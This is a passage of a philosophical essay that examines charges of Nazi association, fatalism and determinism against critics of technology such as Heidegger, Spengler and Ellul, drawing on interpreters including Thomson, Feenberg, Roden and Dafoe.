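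Klement points out that such arguments prove little. A person who consults a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions has no justification for believing the answers, but about half of them will be right. To show that a belief is probably false, a critic would have to show that the believer's way of forming beliefs produces false ones more often than true ones, and few ways of forming beliefs are that bad. Usually the critic removes a reason to believe something without giving a reason to disbelieve it.

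The Nazi campaign against smoking, which the Blog of the APA article uses to illustrate the fallacy, is a good case for trying all three tests. German scientists were among the first to link smoking with cancer, and Hitler, who loathed tobacco, gave his own money to an institute that studied its dangers. When Western governments later considered smoking bans, the tobacco industry quickly pointed out that the Nazis had thought of them first.

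Nobody has to trust the German scientists about the link between smoking and lung cancer, because Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill found it in Britain in 1950 and many others have confirmed it. Hitler would have detested smoking whatever the research showed, so his conviction isn't evidence, but the British findings didn't depend on it. The claim that smoke causes cancer doesn't include a premise about race either. The regime also argued that Germans owed it to their race to stay healthy, and that argument does rest on a racial premise, which is why it fails. A legislator can therefore accept the medical finding, reject the racial duty and justify a ban by the harm that smoke does to bystanders. Judging the campaign as a whole would mean either accepting the racial argument or rejecting the medical one, so the legislator has to judge each claim separately.

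### Heidegger's critique in four claims

Carman similarly asked which parts of Heidegger's history of being antisemitism discredits, if it discredits only some of them, and complained that Trawny's book never became that specific. Heidegger's critique of technology contains at least four claims: modern technology treats things as resources, this way of seeing drives out every other, being itself has sent this way of seeing as a destiny, and certain peoples have a special role in that destiny.

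Readers can assess Heidegger's claim about resources without relying on his authority. He supports it with examples such as the dammed Rhine and the airliner, which anyone can check by finding out how a power company or an airline plans its work. He uses no premise about race or nation. He was attached to rural life and distrusted the cities, so he may well have believed the claim whatever the facts were, but in that case his belief adds no support beyond the examples. People with very different politics have also found the description accurate. Berdinesen (2023), in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, finds an echo of enframing in Jonas's thesis that the promise of modern technology has turned into a threat. Jonas had been Heidegger's student, so he did not discover the idea independently. Ellul's work is stronger evidence because he reached a comparable description through law and sociology.

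The claim that this way of seeing drives out every other is less secure. It contains no political premise, but it concerns what millions of people can no longer perceive, and Heidegger supports it with little more than the contrast between the dammed river and the river in Hölderlin's hymn. Otherwise he relies on his own sense of the age, and there are signs that he would have had this sense whatever he observed. Nelson (2017), in *Heidegger's Black Notebooks*, reports that Heidegger came to regard Nazi Germany, the United States and the Soviet Union as metaphysically the same, and that after the war he saw democracy as a greater form of fascism. Someone who gives the same diagnosis to Roosevelt's America and Hitler's Germany is probably not responding to what he observes. The claim could still be true, but its supporters would have to find out, for example, whether foresters and hydrologists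 really lose the ability to see a wood or a river as anything but stock.

Heidegger's authority is almost the only support for the claim that enframing is a destiny sent by being. The reviewer, in the Jewish Review of Books' *National Socialism, World Jewry, and the History of Being*, objects that nobody can demonstrate Heidegger's supposed insights, and quotes his statement that being "is It itself". Admirers may argue that such a profound thinker would not speak of a destiny unless he had glimpsed one. Klement shows that arguments of this kind work only if a belief's truth best explains why someone holds it, so a critic who finds a better explanation defeats the argument without committing a fallacy.

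Nelson supplies material for a better explanation of Heidegger's history of being. That history runs from Greece to Germany and ignores social, political and non-Western history, as one might expect from a German professor with his loyalties. The idea also became convenient after 1945. Nelson quotes Habermas's charge that Heidegger turned fascism into a destiny of being and so relieved individuals of blame. This cannot explain where the idea came from, because Heidegger was already writing the history of being in the 1930s, but it may help to explain why he never gave it up. A defender can reply that Heidegger argues from the texts of Plato, Descartes and Nietzsche, which readers can examine for themselves. But at best those texts show that philosophers changed their minds about what it is to exist, not that being caused the change.

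The claim about peoples fails on its content. One half of it is the stereotype of the calculating, rootless Jew, which Heidegger used in a few passages of the Black Notebooks. This half is easy to separate from his account of technology because, as Nelson points out, Heidegger placed Jews outside the Greek and German history that supposedly produced modern technology. The other half is the idea that the history of being has chosen the Germans to renew the question of being. Nelson finds this idea in the rector's speech of 1933 and again in the *Spiegel* interview of 1966. It is harder to remove because it gives Heidegger's story of destiny its direction and its hoped-for ending. A reader who gives up the German mission has little reason to keep the destiny, but can keep everything Heidegger says about the power station.

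Nelson also objects to what Heidegger left out, which none of the three tests covers. Heidegger's philosophy has no place for individual rights, justice, equality, or the suffering of non-Germans, and he treats democracy as one more instrument of planning. These omissions do not make the claim about resources false, but anyone who adopts it needs to get an ethics from somewhere else, as Jonas did.

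### Machines and the interwar right

Some opponents make the broader charge that criticism of technology is reactionary by nature and that Heidegger merely showed where it leads. The best evidence against them is the historian Jeffrey Herf's *Reactionary Modernism* (1984), a study of right-wing German authors of the 1920s and 1930s, including Ernst Jünger, Carl Schmitt, Werner Sombart and Spengler, and of engineers who wrote for professional journals. These men despised the Enlightenment and parliamentary government but were enthusiastic about machinery. They reconciled these attitudes by treating technology as an expression of German will and creativity, and by blaming its ugly effects on commerce, which many of them identified with Jews. Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, praised the result as a "steely romanticism".

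Spengler belongs in this group even though he wrote that the maker had become the slave of his creation. In *Man and Technics* he accused Europeans of betraying themselves by sharing their technical knowledge with non-white peoples, who would use it against them. That complaint has a racial premise and fails on its content, but it is about Europeans losing their monopoly on machines, so it is hardly a case against machines.

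The writers Herf studied show that far-right politics did not require criticism of technology, but the two were sometimes linked. Ludwig Klages, who mourned the destruction of nature before the First World War, was an antisemite, and Walther Darré, Hitler's minister of agriculture, preached a cult of the peasantry. But several of the twentieth century's harshest critics of technology opposed fascism at some personal sacrifice. Ellul lost his university post under the Vichy government, joined the Resistance and helped Jews to escape. Günther Anders, another of Heidegger's students, fled Germany in 1933 and later campaigned against nuclear weapons. The American historian Lewis Mumford urged his country to resist Hitler when many of his friends wanted to stay out of the war. Because critics of technology have held such different political views, readers cannot infer a critic's politics from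 the criticism alone.

Even Heidegger fits the broader charge badly, since his critique of technology drew him away from the Nazi regime, though no closer to democracy. Nelson notes that Heidegger never objected to the destruction of citizens' rights or of human lives.

### Wolin on Heidegger's students

Richard Wolin makes a subtler accusation in *Heidegger's Children* (2001). He argues that Hannah Arendt, Karl Löwith, Jonas and Marcuse, Jewish students of Heidegger whom the Nazis forced into exile, kept anti-modern and anti-democratic habits of thought they had learned from him, though he does not call them fascists. This is more than guilt by association, because he names particular habits that readers can look for in the students' books.

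John Abromeit, a historian of critical theory, defends Marcuse in *Left Heideggerianism or Phenomenological Marxism?* He concedes that Marcuse borrowed from Heidegger, and even more from Edmund Husserl, Heidegger's teacher, but argues that Marcuse fitted these ideas into a Marxist theory. The dates support this argument. Marcuse went to study with Heidegger in 1928 because of Heidegger's account of history and human existence, not because of technology. Marx's early manuscripts, first published in 1932, gave him what he had been missing. In his first article for the Frankfurt School's institute, he attacked Heidegger and Schmitt for devaluing reason. By 1936 he was defending Descartes, whom Heidegger blamed for much of modern philosophy, because Descartes measured the conditions of life against rational thought. He did not publish his first essay on technology until 1941.

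Marcuse's later writing on technology also differs from Heidegger's. He had Nazi Germany in mind when he developed the idea of technological rationality, the belief that reason is already built into an efficient system of production. He described Nazism as a German form of technocracy, in which the needs of the machinery dictated how people thought and felt. Yet he also expected machines to free people from most necessary labour, and he thought that standardised tasks made it harder to justify hierarchies based on special training. Abromeit concludes that Marcuse was no romantic opponent of modernity, and quotes a passage from *Eros and Civilization* (1955) in which Marcuse says that liberation seems to require completing the alienation of labour instead of stopping it.

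Abromeit makes a good case that Marcuse's theory of technology did not come from Heidegger, but this does not clear Marcuse of every anti-democratic tendency. In a 1965 essay on tolerance, Marcuse proposed withdrawing toleration from right-wing movements, arguing that manipulated citizens could not judge freely. That proposal deserves criticism whether it came from Heidegger, Marx or neither.

### Jonas on the advantages of tyranny

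Jonas is a harder case for anyone answering Wolin. He fought against Germany in the British army's Jewish Brigade, and his mother was murdered at Auschwitz. Yet in *The Imperative of Responsibility* he considered the advantages of tyranny in an ecological emergency. Rulers who face no elections can quickly impose sacrifices that voters would refuse. He wondered whether political science might need "a new Machiavelli", who would have to teach in strict secrecy, and raised the possibility of a "noble lie", Plato's term for a falsehood that rulers tell for the public good. He called this a dangerous game.

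*Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) collects reactions to Jonas's pages on benign tyranny and the noble lie. Wolin points to Jonas's suggestion that a benign tyranny might have to curb people's destructive habits. Marianna Gensabella Furnari finds the noble lie self-contradictory, since it uses coercion to produce a responsibility that ought to come from freedom. Vittorio Hösle admires the same pages as one of the subtlest texts in the political philosophy of the century. Jonas takes his language here from Plato and Machiavelli, so Heidegger is not an obvious source for these ideas.

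Dinneen defends Jonas by reading the remarks as part of his "heuristics of fear", his method of using forecasts of disaster to guide decisions. On this reading, tyranny is one of those disasters, and Jonas describes it so that people will change their habits willingly while they still have the choice. Jonas published the passage, which supports Dinneen, because publishing it would be strange if he seriously planned a secret teaching. Dinneen's reading makes the remarks less sinister, but it doesn't make them democratic. A warning frightens people only if they believe the threat could happen, and Jonas seems to have thought that tyranny would also be justified in the worst case.

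The tests that apply to Heidegger also help here. Jonas's duty to people not yet born contains no premise in favour of tyranny. To get from the duty to tyranny, he has to assume that democracies cannot accept sacrifices in time and that an autocrat would know which ones to impose. Both assumptions can be checked against evidence. Elected British governments kept food rationing going until 1954, nine years after the war, although it lost them votes. Soviet planners, who had no voters to fear, diverted the rivers that fed the Aral Sea to grow cotton, and most of the sea dried up.

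## The charge of fatalism against Spengler and Heidegger

The charge of fatalism is about what Spengler and Heidegger wrote, so their conduct in 1933 has little bearing on it. Opponents use the word for three separate complaints: that a critic thinks the outcome is fixed, that he thinks action is useless, or that he thinks action is wrong. A writer can hold one of these views without the others. A doctor may know that her patient will die within a month and still be able to relieve his pain. A farmer in a drought can't make it rain, though it may rain anyway. Someone who lies awake may fall asleep at any moment, but trying harder keeps him awake longer.

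### Spengler's soldier

Spengler openly says the outcome is fixed. German History in Documents and Images, an online collection, describes his main work as an effort to show that all cultures flourish and decline by "immutable laws". On the last page of *The Decline of the West*, he tells readers that they have only "the freedom to do the necessary or to do nothing", and that history will complete its task with the individual or against him. He closes with a Latin line from Seneca that means fate leads the willing and drags the unwilling.

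In *Man and Technics*, Spengler applies this to machines. He divides industrial society into heads (inventors, engineers and managers) and hands (workers). He argues that neither group can change the course of machine technology, because it grew out of an inner need of Western people and is now approaching its end. He also rules out a planned retreat. "Optimism is cowardice", he writes, and he ends the book with a Roman soldier whose bones lay in front of a door in Pompeii, and who died at his post because nobody remembered to relieve him when Vesuvius erupted.

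Spengler therefore thinks that nobody can avert the end, but he still demands action, and he praises Achilles for preferring a short life of great deeds to a long and empty one. About two years after Spengler's death, an essayist in the American literary quarterly VQR remarked that he had prescribed heroic death for Western man and then "died quietly in his bed". The joke doesn't refute the theory, but Spengler's soldier is a poor model even for someone who believes it. He protected nobody by staying, and he could have led people out of the city. A reader who accepts that Western technology is nearly finished can still ask who will suffer from its decline and how to help them, as the doctor does with her patient.

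Spengler rejected the word "pessimism". In a 1921 essay, which appears in English in *Prussian Socialism & Other Essays* (2018), he explained that "decline" did not mean catastrophe and that he could have written "fulfilment" instead. According to a more sympathetic essay in VQR, he called optimism cowardly when it came from fear of admitting that all life is transient. These explanations don't answer the charge of fatalism, though they may satisfy readers who found him gloomy, because calling the outcome fulfilment doesn't make it any less inevitable.

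Spengler's own account of how industrial civilization will end makes that end look less inevitable. In *The Decline of the West* he argues that industry depends on about a hundred thousand trained engineers and will fail when, and only when, gifted people stop joining them. He also calls Europeans' sharing of their technical knowledge "treason to technics", which assumes that they could have kept it to themselves. The outcome then depends on which careers students choose and what companies and universities share, and people can make those choices differently. Spengler could reply that the choices are symptoms of a culture's old age, but then calling them treason makes little sense. His evidence, a resemblance between eight high cultures, shows at most how earlier cultures ended. It can't show that people who know about those cultures must repeat their course.

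Spengler's belief in a fixed course also had political consequences. In *The Decline of the West*, he predicts that the age of liberalism and democracy is nearly over and that the masses will accept the victory of new Caesars with resignation. The book had sold more than a hundred thousand copies by 1926, when Germany was a young republic with powerful enemies. Readers who thought democracy was bound to lose had less reason to defend it.

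### The *Spiegel* interview

In the 1966 *Spiegel* interview, Heidegger said that human beings could not master the essence of technology by themselves. His interviewers asked whether this was too pessimistic a view of a tool. Heidegger replied that "pessimism" and "optimism" were both too narrow for the question, and denied that modern technology was a tool at all. He also refused to say that technology had overpowered people, saying only that they had not yet found a way to respond to its essence.

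The editors then objected that power stations were running, production was rising and people in the developed countries were well provided for. Heidegger answered that this smooth functioning itself disturbed him, because it always led to more functioning and tore people away from the earth.

The most famous exchange begins when the editors ask whether an individual, or philosophy, can still influence this "web of inevitabilities". Heidegger replies that neither philosophy nor any other human thought or effort can immediately change the state of the world, and that "only a god can still save us." People can prepare a readiness, through thinking and poetry, for the god's appearance or for his absence as they go under, but they cannot summon him by thinking. Heidegger adds that human beings do not make the world what it is, but it could not be what it is without them.

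Interpreters disagree about what Heidegger means by a god. Thomson takes it to be an event that would change a whole culture's values all at once. He suggests that the May 1968 student revolt in Paris, which inspired Feenberg, may have seemed for a time to be the arrival of such a god. The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben, in *Only a god can save us now* (2025), argues that people can do without a god they can name, as long as they can still perceive a face or a blade of grass as divine. He also points out that Heidegger was not making a prophecy, since he wanted people to be ready for the god's absence as well.

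Agamben's remark about prophecy counts against the claim that Heidegger thought the outcome was fixed, since someone sure of rescue or of ruin would not prepare for both. Heidegger's word "immediate" also leaves room for slower effects, and he told the editors that a way of thinking might need three hundred years to have an effect. But the interview strongly supports the complaint that he thought action useless, since he believed people could prepare for either outcome but not influence which one came.

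### Marcuse and Feenberg on self-direction

Long before the interview, Marcuse had accused Heidegger of surrender. In a 1934 essay, which Thomson quotes, he called Heidegger's position a "hopeless heteronomism". Heteronomy means living by a law from outside oneself. Marcuse thought that Heidegger had abandoned the Enlightenment's idea of freedom, that people can use reason to choose the ends of their lives as well as the means. He was attacking the Heidegger of the rectorate, who had asked for obedience to Hitler but had not told anyone to wait. A new argument is needed to apply the objection to the later writings on technology.

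Feenberg explains Heidegger's fatalism with Marx's idea of fetishism, the habit of mistaking a relation between people for a power that belongs to things. People do this when they talk about what the market demands and forget the buyers and employers who make the demands. Feenberg argues that Heidegger makes the same mistake about technology, treating dull jobs and rigid bureaucracies as destiny because he never looks at the design decisions that partly cause them. As Scharff summarises Feenberg's view in *Feenberg on Marcuse*, people aren't limited to enduring further dehumanisation or waiting for a new god, because they can also try to make technology more democratic.

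### Destiny without compulsion

Thomson accepts that Heidegger denies people control over how technology makes things appear, but he thinks "fatalism" is the wrong word. For Heidegger, enframing is a destiny and not a fate. Thomson quotes Hubert Dreyfus, an American interpreter of Heidegger, who wrote that people's understanding of themselves as resources has been building up since Plato but that "we are not stuck with it".

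Heidegger's texts support this reading. In *The Question Concerning Technology*, he writes that destining, his word for how an age receives its view of things, "is never a fate that compels". Heidegger (1962) adds in *The Turning* that each destining moves towards a moment that sends it into another. His German word, *Geschick*, usually means skill or aptitude as well as fate, and he connects it with a verb for sending. So he thinks of enframing as a historical stage that began and may give way to something else.

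Language change shows that something can lie outside anyone's control without being fixed. Nobody planned the change from Chaucer's English to today's, and no speaker can decide alone what a word will mean, yet the change came about entirely through people talking. The comparison also weakens the accusation of fetishism, because a thing can be wholly human and still have no one in charge of it. But governments sometimes change a language on purpose, as Turkey did in 1928 when it replaced its Arabic script with a Latin alphabet within months. Heidegger would need to show that ways of seeing things are harder to reform than ways of writing, but he only asserts it.

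Heidegger makes his strongest claims about the uselessness of trying to control technology in his *Memorial Address*, a speech he gave in 1955 in his home town of Messkirch. He says that no group of statesmen, scientists or industrialists can "brake or direct the progress of history in the atomic age", and that technical advance can never be stopped. He adds that people would be helpless victims of technology only if they gave up meditative thinking, which is reflection on what things mean rather than calculation for a purpose. He also expects engineers to succeed in making atomic energy safe. He evidently thought that people could control reactors and change their own attitude to technology, but could not stop its advance.

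Heidegger did believe that nobody can stop a technology, and politics has sometimes proved him wrong. In 1978 Austrians voted narrowly not to open a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it never went into operation. Heidegger's defenders can point out that Austria later built a coal-fired station nearby, so the country still treated nature as a store of energy. The vote refutes his claim but doesn't settle whether voters can change the way of seeing behind the technology.

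### Releasement and the Amish

Heidegger's positive advice is releasement (*Gelassenheit*), the attitude of using devices while refusing to be ruled by them. In the speech where he describes it, he says that people should let technical devices into their daily lives and also leave them outside, and that this takes persistent, courageous thinking. Feenberg at one point translates the German word as resignation and passivity. Schürmann, in *Heidegger and the Mystical Tradition*, traces it to the medieval preacher Meister Eckhart, who used it to mean a practical transformation of a person's life. Heidegger's own account is mostly about thinking, and he says little about what a released person would do on an ordinary day.

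Thomson fills this gap with the example of the Amish, Protestant farming communities in North America known for avoiding much modern technology. Drawing on a 1999 report in *Wired*, he describes them as selective users of technology who may live with a new device for years before deciding whether it will bring people together or pull them apart. Some accept electric barbecues but not cars. Some leave their mobile phones in the outhouse overnight so that calls won't interrupt conversation at home.

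The Amish show that people can choose devices by a standard other than efficiency, and that doing so takes effort. Their practice comes from their own religious tradition, not from Heidegger, and they use the word *Gelassenheit* for yielding to God and to the community. Their choices also depend on church districts, which set the rules and may exclude members who break them. Heidegger describes *Gelassenheit*, or releasement, without any such body, so the Amish are better evidence for collective rules about technology than for his version of the idea.

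The Amish example also raises a difficulty for Thomson. If choosing devices carefully changes how the Amish see the world, then people can do something about enframing. If it doesn't, their choices do nothing to reduce what Heidegger considers the main danger. Thomson's best answer comes in a passage about Feenberg, where Thomson describes a view he calls Heideggerian, that people cannot directly control the direction of technology but can influence it in small ways by recognising and supporting good changes when they occur. This view is no longer fatalistic, but it concedes much of what Feenberg wanted.

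Heidegger's test for releasement is that people should be able to let go of their devices at any time. Thomson admits that pacemakers and hearing aids are counter-examples. A city's water supply is another, because residents can't go without it, even in turns, to show that they are free. The test works best for devices such as televisions, which people can switch off without harming themselves or others.

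### When trying to control technology makes it worse

Some of Heidegger's remarks also invite the complaint that he thinks action is wrong. In *The Question Concerning Technology*, he says that people remain chained to technology whether they passionately affirm it or deny it. Thomson explains that Heidegger sees the urge to master technology as part of the problem, because a person who wants to manage everything already sees the world as something to manage. On this reasoning, trying to master technology is self-defeating, as trying to fall asleep can be.

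The argument applies only to some attempts at control. An agency that regulates a river to maximize its fish catch treats the river as stock, however strict its rules are. People who campaign against damming the river because they love it are also trying to control what happens, but they don't see the river as a resource. Heidegger gives no good reason to think their campaign would strengthen enframing. The charge that he condemned all action is therefore too broad, though he invited it by rarely distinguishing between kinds of control.

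### Heidegger's doubts about democracy

In the *Spiegel* interview Heidegger said the decisive question was which political system could suit the technological age. He had no answer, but he was "not convinced that it is democracy". He thought existing political arrangements were half-measures, because they assumed people controlled technology.

Heidegger's claim that human beings cannot master the essence of technology gives him no grounds for singling out democracy. If he is right, a monarch or a party dictatorship can't master it either, and the choice between political systems has to depend on something else, such as how they treat their citizens. His doubts about democracy were also older than this argument. An essay in The New York Review of Books reports that he despised the party system of the Weimar Republic and liked to quote Homer's line that the rule of the many is not good. After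 the war he complained of the "democratized decay" of Germany's institutions. Thomson, who defends him against the charge of fatalism, still concludes that he probably left no room for a democratic technology, and blames his "excessively dim view of democracy".

Scharff gives a better reason for Heidegger's lack of a political programme. Heidegger wanted to know how people can think about their situation when technical habits of mind already shape the questions they ask. A reformer who skips this question may settle for changes that, "in the deepest existential sense, change nothing". Scharff is right that a more efficient or more popular way of exploiting a river would not have satisfied Heidegger, and that Heidegger could reasonably say so without proposing a law.

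Some questions can't wait for a change in how people see the world. If a dam is going to flood a valley, its residents want to know who decides, how they can object and where they will live. Heidegger's account of the Rhine may help them explain what they will lose, but he offers them no procedure for defending the valley, and he distrusted the elected bodies they could appeal to.

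## Ellul's autonomous technique and the charge of determinism

Like Heidegger, Ellul believed that technology had escaped human direction. Heidegger explained this as a destiny sent by being, but Ellul argued from looms, harbours, kitchen sinks and police files, so his claim is easier to check. His opponents call him a determinist because he holds that technique develops by its own laws while society adapts to it.

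### Six characteristics of modern technique

Ellul discusses six characteristics of modern technique at length. Matlack (2014), in *Confronting the Technological Society*, notes that Ellul sets aside two more, rationality and artificiality, because he thinks other scholars have covered them.

Ellul uses "automatism" to mean that people no longer choose between methods. He argues that once specialists have measured two methods, nothing remains to decide, just as nobody decides that four is greater than three. Surgeons who learn to perform a previously impossible operation do not treat it as one option among several. Ellul sees the same thing in politics, which once depended on tact and the occasional genius. Lenin then worked out a method that even a mediocre politician could follow, and his opponents could compete only by finding a method of their own. Ellul adds that people who interfere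 with technical progress meet with outrage. He recalls a union leader who drew a storm of protest by saying that "in a period of recession, productivity is a social scourge".

Ellul states two laws of self-augmentation, the tendency of technical progress to produce further technical progress. Within a given civilization, technical progress is irreversible, and it tends to grow geometrically because each new technique can combine with existing ones. Technical solutions also create technical problems. For example, manufacturers sold waste-disposal units that flush kitchen scraps down the sink to save housework. The scraps polluted the rivers, so engineers had to find ways of adding oxygen to the water for the bacteria that break down waste. Ellul thinks that individual inventors matter less and less. As evidence, he points out that by 1939 researchers in five countries had reached almost the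 same stage in work on splitting the atom.

Ellul's third characteristic of technique is monism, the claim that all techniques form a whole, so people cannot keep the good ones and drop the bad. His clearest example is the police. Citizens welcome better ways of catching criminals, but to be sure of catching them, the police have to know what everyone is doing. In 1951 the Paris police chief described files on anyone the police had ever suspected, including people who had never faced legal proceedings. Ellul attributes this to the methods themselves, which serve both to catch criminals and to watch everyone else, rather than to a wicked government. He argues similarly that scientists had to develop the atomic bomb before nuclear power, because the bomb posed simpler problems.

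The necessary linking of techniques is the same idea applied to history. After the flying shuttle of 1733 sped up weaving, weavers needed more yarn, and James Hargreaves invented the spinning jenny to supply it. Spinners then produced more yarn than weavers could use, until Edmund Cartwright built his mechanical loom. Ellul extends the chain beyond textiles. Manufacturers needed banks, railways and customers. Workers crowded into cities, which then needed planners and cheap entertainment. Governments had to coordinate all this, so they developed new methods of administration and propaganda.

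Ellul also attributes universalism to technique, meaning that it spreads to every country and into every activity. He describes the oil port of Lavera, on the French Mediterranean coast, whose builders had to meet international requirements for channel depth, docks and storage because modern tankers exceeded 30,000 tons. French ports without such facilities had to use small boats to unload the tankers, at an extra cost of about three dollars a ton. Colonized peoples took up European machines because they had seen what the machines could do and hoped to use them against their conquerors.

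The most disputed characteristic is autonomy, meaning that economic, political and moral considerations no longer determine the course of technique. The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor treated the factory as a closed organism and set aside what it produced and why. Ellul also borrows an example about bread from the historian Sigfried Giedion. Dough is a living substance and is hard to work by machine, so the first mechanised bakeries saved no time. Manufacturers tried to change the bread to suit the machines, but succeeded only when customers' taste changed too.

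An invented example shows how these characteristics could produce a result that nobody steers or wants, even though everyone acts sensibly. A mayor wants fewer cars in her city. Her engineers measure the delays and recommend wider roads, which attract more drivers, who then need car parks. She cannot keep ambulances and delivery vans without also having accidents. Shops, schools and offices have moved to places that people can reach only by car. *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff* (Hanks and Hanks, 2015) makes this point about suburbs, where scattered houses make an underground railway impractical. Neighbouring cities follow the same road standards. When the mayor says that children should be able to play in the street, her staff treat this as a sentiment and the traffic count as a fact.

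### Agents, profits and counterexamples

Ellul often writes as if technique were a person. He says it "tolerates no judgment from without and accepts no limitation", and in 1980 he called technology an "organism". At a conference in Santa Barbara in 1962, the Jesuit scholar Walter Ong agreed with much of an essay Ellul had sent but, Matlack reports, complained that Ellul made technology "a Frankenstein's monster". Feenberg's charge of fetishism against Heidegger applies here too, because Ellul's claims often lose their force when a reader names the people involved. He writes that technique demands immediate application because it is so expensive. On his own account, the demand comes from investors who want money and governments that want prestige or force, and he admits that without these motives there would be no money for technical research. If investors and governments wanted something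 else, they would pay for different research.

Ellul's comparison of technical choice to the fact that four is greater than three leaves out the decision about what a method is for, since a method is efficient only for some purpose. He mentions factories that gave up a high-output system for a steadier one that might produce less per worker. He describes this as an improvement in method, although the managers had changed their minds about what they wanted.

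Some critics object that Ellul ignores the people who profit from technology. Elwell, in his chapter *The Technological System*, is sympathetic to Ellul but finds that he plays down the role of businesses and governments in innovation. Early printers ran their shops for profit and constantly looked for new markets, while churches, states and scholars used the press for their own ends. Armies' need for accurate artillery calculations led to one of the first electronic computers. The US Department of Defense later built the network that grew into the internet.

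Ellul himself reports that companies bought the patents on new machines and left them unused, and that in 1933 buyers acquired the machines of England's largest glass factory and destroyed them. These owners stopped a technique because it threatened their profits. Ellul replies that capitalism cannot go on like this and will disappear, but his prediction does not explain how the owners could block a technique. Hanks and Hanks defend him by arguing that engineers, managers and politicians each control only a fragment of the system. They are right, but control of a fragment can matter greatly. They cite the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, in which the US Congress limited what nuclear power companies would have to pay after an accident, because full insurance would have cost too much. Congress could have refused to pass the Act, and the companies that gained from it are easy to identify.

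Ellul also protects his theory from contrary evidence. If a state intervenes in technical matters for sentimental or theoretical reasons, he writes, the effect will be negative or nil. If the intervention works, the state must have acted for reasons of political technique, so two techniques have merely combined. London began charging drivers to enter the city centre in 2003, and fewer cars entered. Ellul could deny that this was a victory over technique, because officials chose the charge for its efficiency. Similarly, he says that every rejection of a technique brings in a new one, so a government that bans the insecticide DDT, whose dangers he describes, only makes way for another product. On these terms, no reform could show that people had steered technique.

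Hanks and Hanks answer that Ellul considers only the larger tendency beyond control, and allows for particular successes, such as the American clean air and water laws, and for accidents, such as the growth of the personal computer industry around San Jose. They also cite Japan, whose rulers restricted firearms while the country was isolated, because guns undermined the samurai, and took them up again in the nineteenth century when foreign powers threatened. Their defence makes the theory more plausible, but the Japanese example conflicts with Ellul's law that technical progress is irreversible, since he allows a retreat only when a whole society collapses, and Japan's had not. The essay *No True Scotland* collects further premodern cases of surprising technological divergence, though its author asks how relevant they are to modern conditions. Japan's return to making guns also suggests that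 the tendency depends on fear of foreign rivals.

### Ellul's replies

Ellul addressed the charge of determinism in his foreword to the American edition of 1964. He did not deny that individuals make decisions, but said that these are not visible at the level he studied, that of large groups and major trends. He compared himself to a doctor who predicts the course of tuberculosis, knowing that the patient may recover unexpectedly or die of a heart attack first. He thought three things could upset his forecast: a general war that destroyed technological society, a growing number of people who understood the threat and resolved to assert their freedom, or an intervention by God. He proposed no remedy, because he saw "not even a beginning of a solution". But he defined freedom as overcoming necessity, and thought that people take the first step towards it when they recognise what constrains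 them.

The foreword shows that Ellul did not think the outcome was fixed. A forecast that holds only if people do nothing can be very useful. An epidemiologist who predicts how many people will die if nobody changes their behaviour hopes to be wrong. But she also estimates how much each change would help, and Ellul does not. He is also less cautious in the main text, where he says that everything must adapt to technical necessity "with mathematical certainty" and that no power on earth can withstand the pressure of technique. Readers who took him for a determinist read those pages correctly.

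Ellul's religion explains how he could be so bleak without despairing. He became a Protestant as a young man, wrote theological books as counterparts to his sociological ones, and complained that nobody used them together. In an interview with Gill, published as *Jacques Ellul*, he said that hope was central to his work and that God interrupts history repeatedly, not only at its end. Readers without his faith can't take much from this, because the hope comes from outside the system he describes. They can still hope that enough people will resist, which Ellul thought his bleakness might encourage. He said he had learned from Marx that people do nothing while they believe things will sort themselves out, and start looking for a solution when the situation seems hopeless.

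Ellul also tried to resist in practice. After the war he served for less than a year on Bordeaux city council, and concluded that politicians were powerless against the bureaucracy. He then put more effort into smaller groups, working with young delinquents and starting an association with his friend Jean Bosc in which Protestant doctors, business people and bankers discussed the practical problems of their work. He never refused to advise the government, though he expected little from it. In *Perspectives on Our Age* he recalls that a commission on violence produced excellent reports that had no effect. In the 1970s he and Bernard Charbonneau, a friend since school, campaigned against a government plan to develop the Aquitaine coast, near Bordeaux, for mass tourism. Matlack suggests that his environmental activism was his most direct and practical challenge to the authority of the technicians.

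The charge of fatalism fits Ellul's life badly, because someone who thinks action useless does not spend years on committees. But his coastal campaign is awkward for his theory. People who want to save dunes and forests from hotels usually have moral or aesthetic reasons, and Ellul held that state intervention for such reasons achieves nothing. If the campaigners persuaded officials to leave even one stretch of coast alone, his claim was too strong.

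### Roden's reconstruction

The philosopher David Roden's *In and Out of Control* tries to separate what is sound in Ellul's theory from what is not. Roden credits Ellul with an advantage over Heidegger because Ellul gives a naturalistic account, in which social conditions that researchers can study allow technique to displace other values, whereas Heidegger writes about how anything can appear to people at all. But Roden argues that Ellul's definition of technique, which makes efficiency its essence, is incompatible with his account of the conditions in which technique becomes autonomous. Techniques can multiply as Ellul describes only if people can repeat them in different settings, and a technique that people can repeat in this way does not have one fixed essence.

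Roden takes his idea of repetition from the French philosopher Jacques Derrida, who argued that a written sign works only because people can use it again in contexts its author never foresaw. Ellul himself gives a good example in operational research, a set of mathematical methods for making decisions. Specialists devised it to help armies, and others soon applied it wherever anyone had a decision to make. The inventors could hardly have prevented this, but the methods can serve different ends, such as increasing a retailer's profits or getting a charity's food to more villages.

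Roden concludes that technical change may be self-augmenting and uncontrollable, much as Ellul thought, but that there are no grounds for saying it prescribes a particular set of values. In Feenberg's terms, Roden keeps the substantivist's belief that nobody controls technology but gives up the belief that technology commits society to one way of life. This weaker theory is easier to accept, but it still has to explain why people so often adopt techniques whose effects they dislike, since being able to copy a technique does not give them a reason to.

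### Dafoe on competition

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe complains that scholars mostly use the term "technological determinism" to dismiss other people's views. He proposes using it for a family of claims that put more emphasis on technology's independence and its effects on society. Technology can have large effects without being independent. A historian might think that governments freely chose to build motorways, and also that the motorways largely determined where people then lived. The meaning of such claims also depends on what "technology" covers. Ellul counts administration as a technique, so when he writes that technique has transformed the state, he is partly saying that one part of the state has transformed the rest.

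Constructivists explain technologies by the choices of the social groups involved. Dafoe thinks that they and the determinists may both be right, at different scales. Someone who studies one company for ten years will find quarrels, accidents and rejected designs, while someone who compares many countries over two centuries will find that most acquired railways, electricity and modern artillery.

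Allan Dafoe calls the mechanism behind the larger pattern "military–economic adaptationism". It can produce that pattern without anyone intending it, because states and companies with more powerful technologies tend to defeat or outsell their competitors, which must then copy them or disappear.

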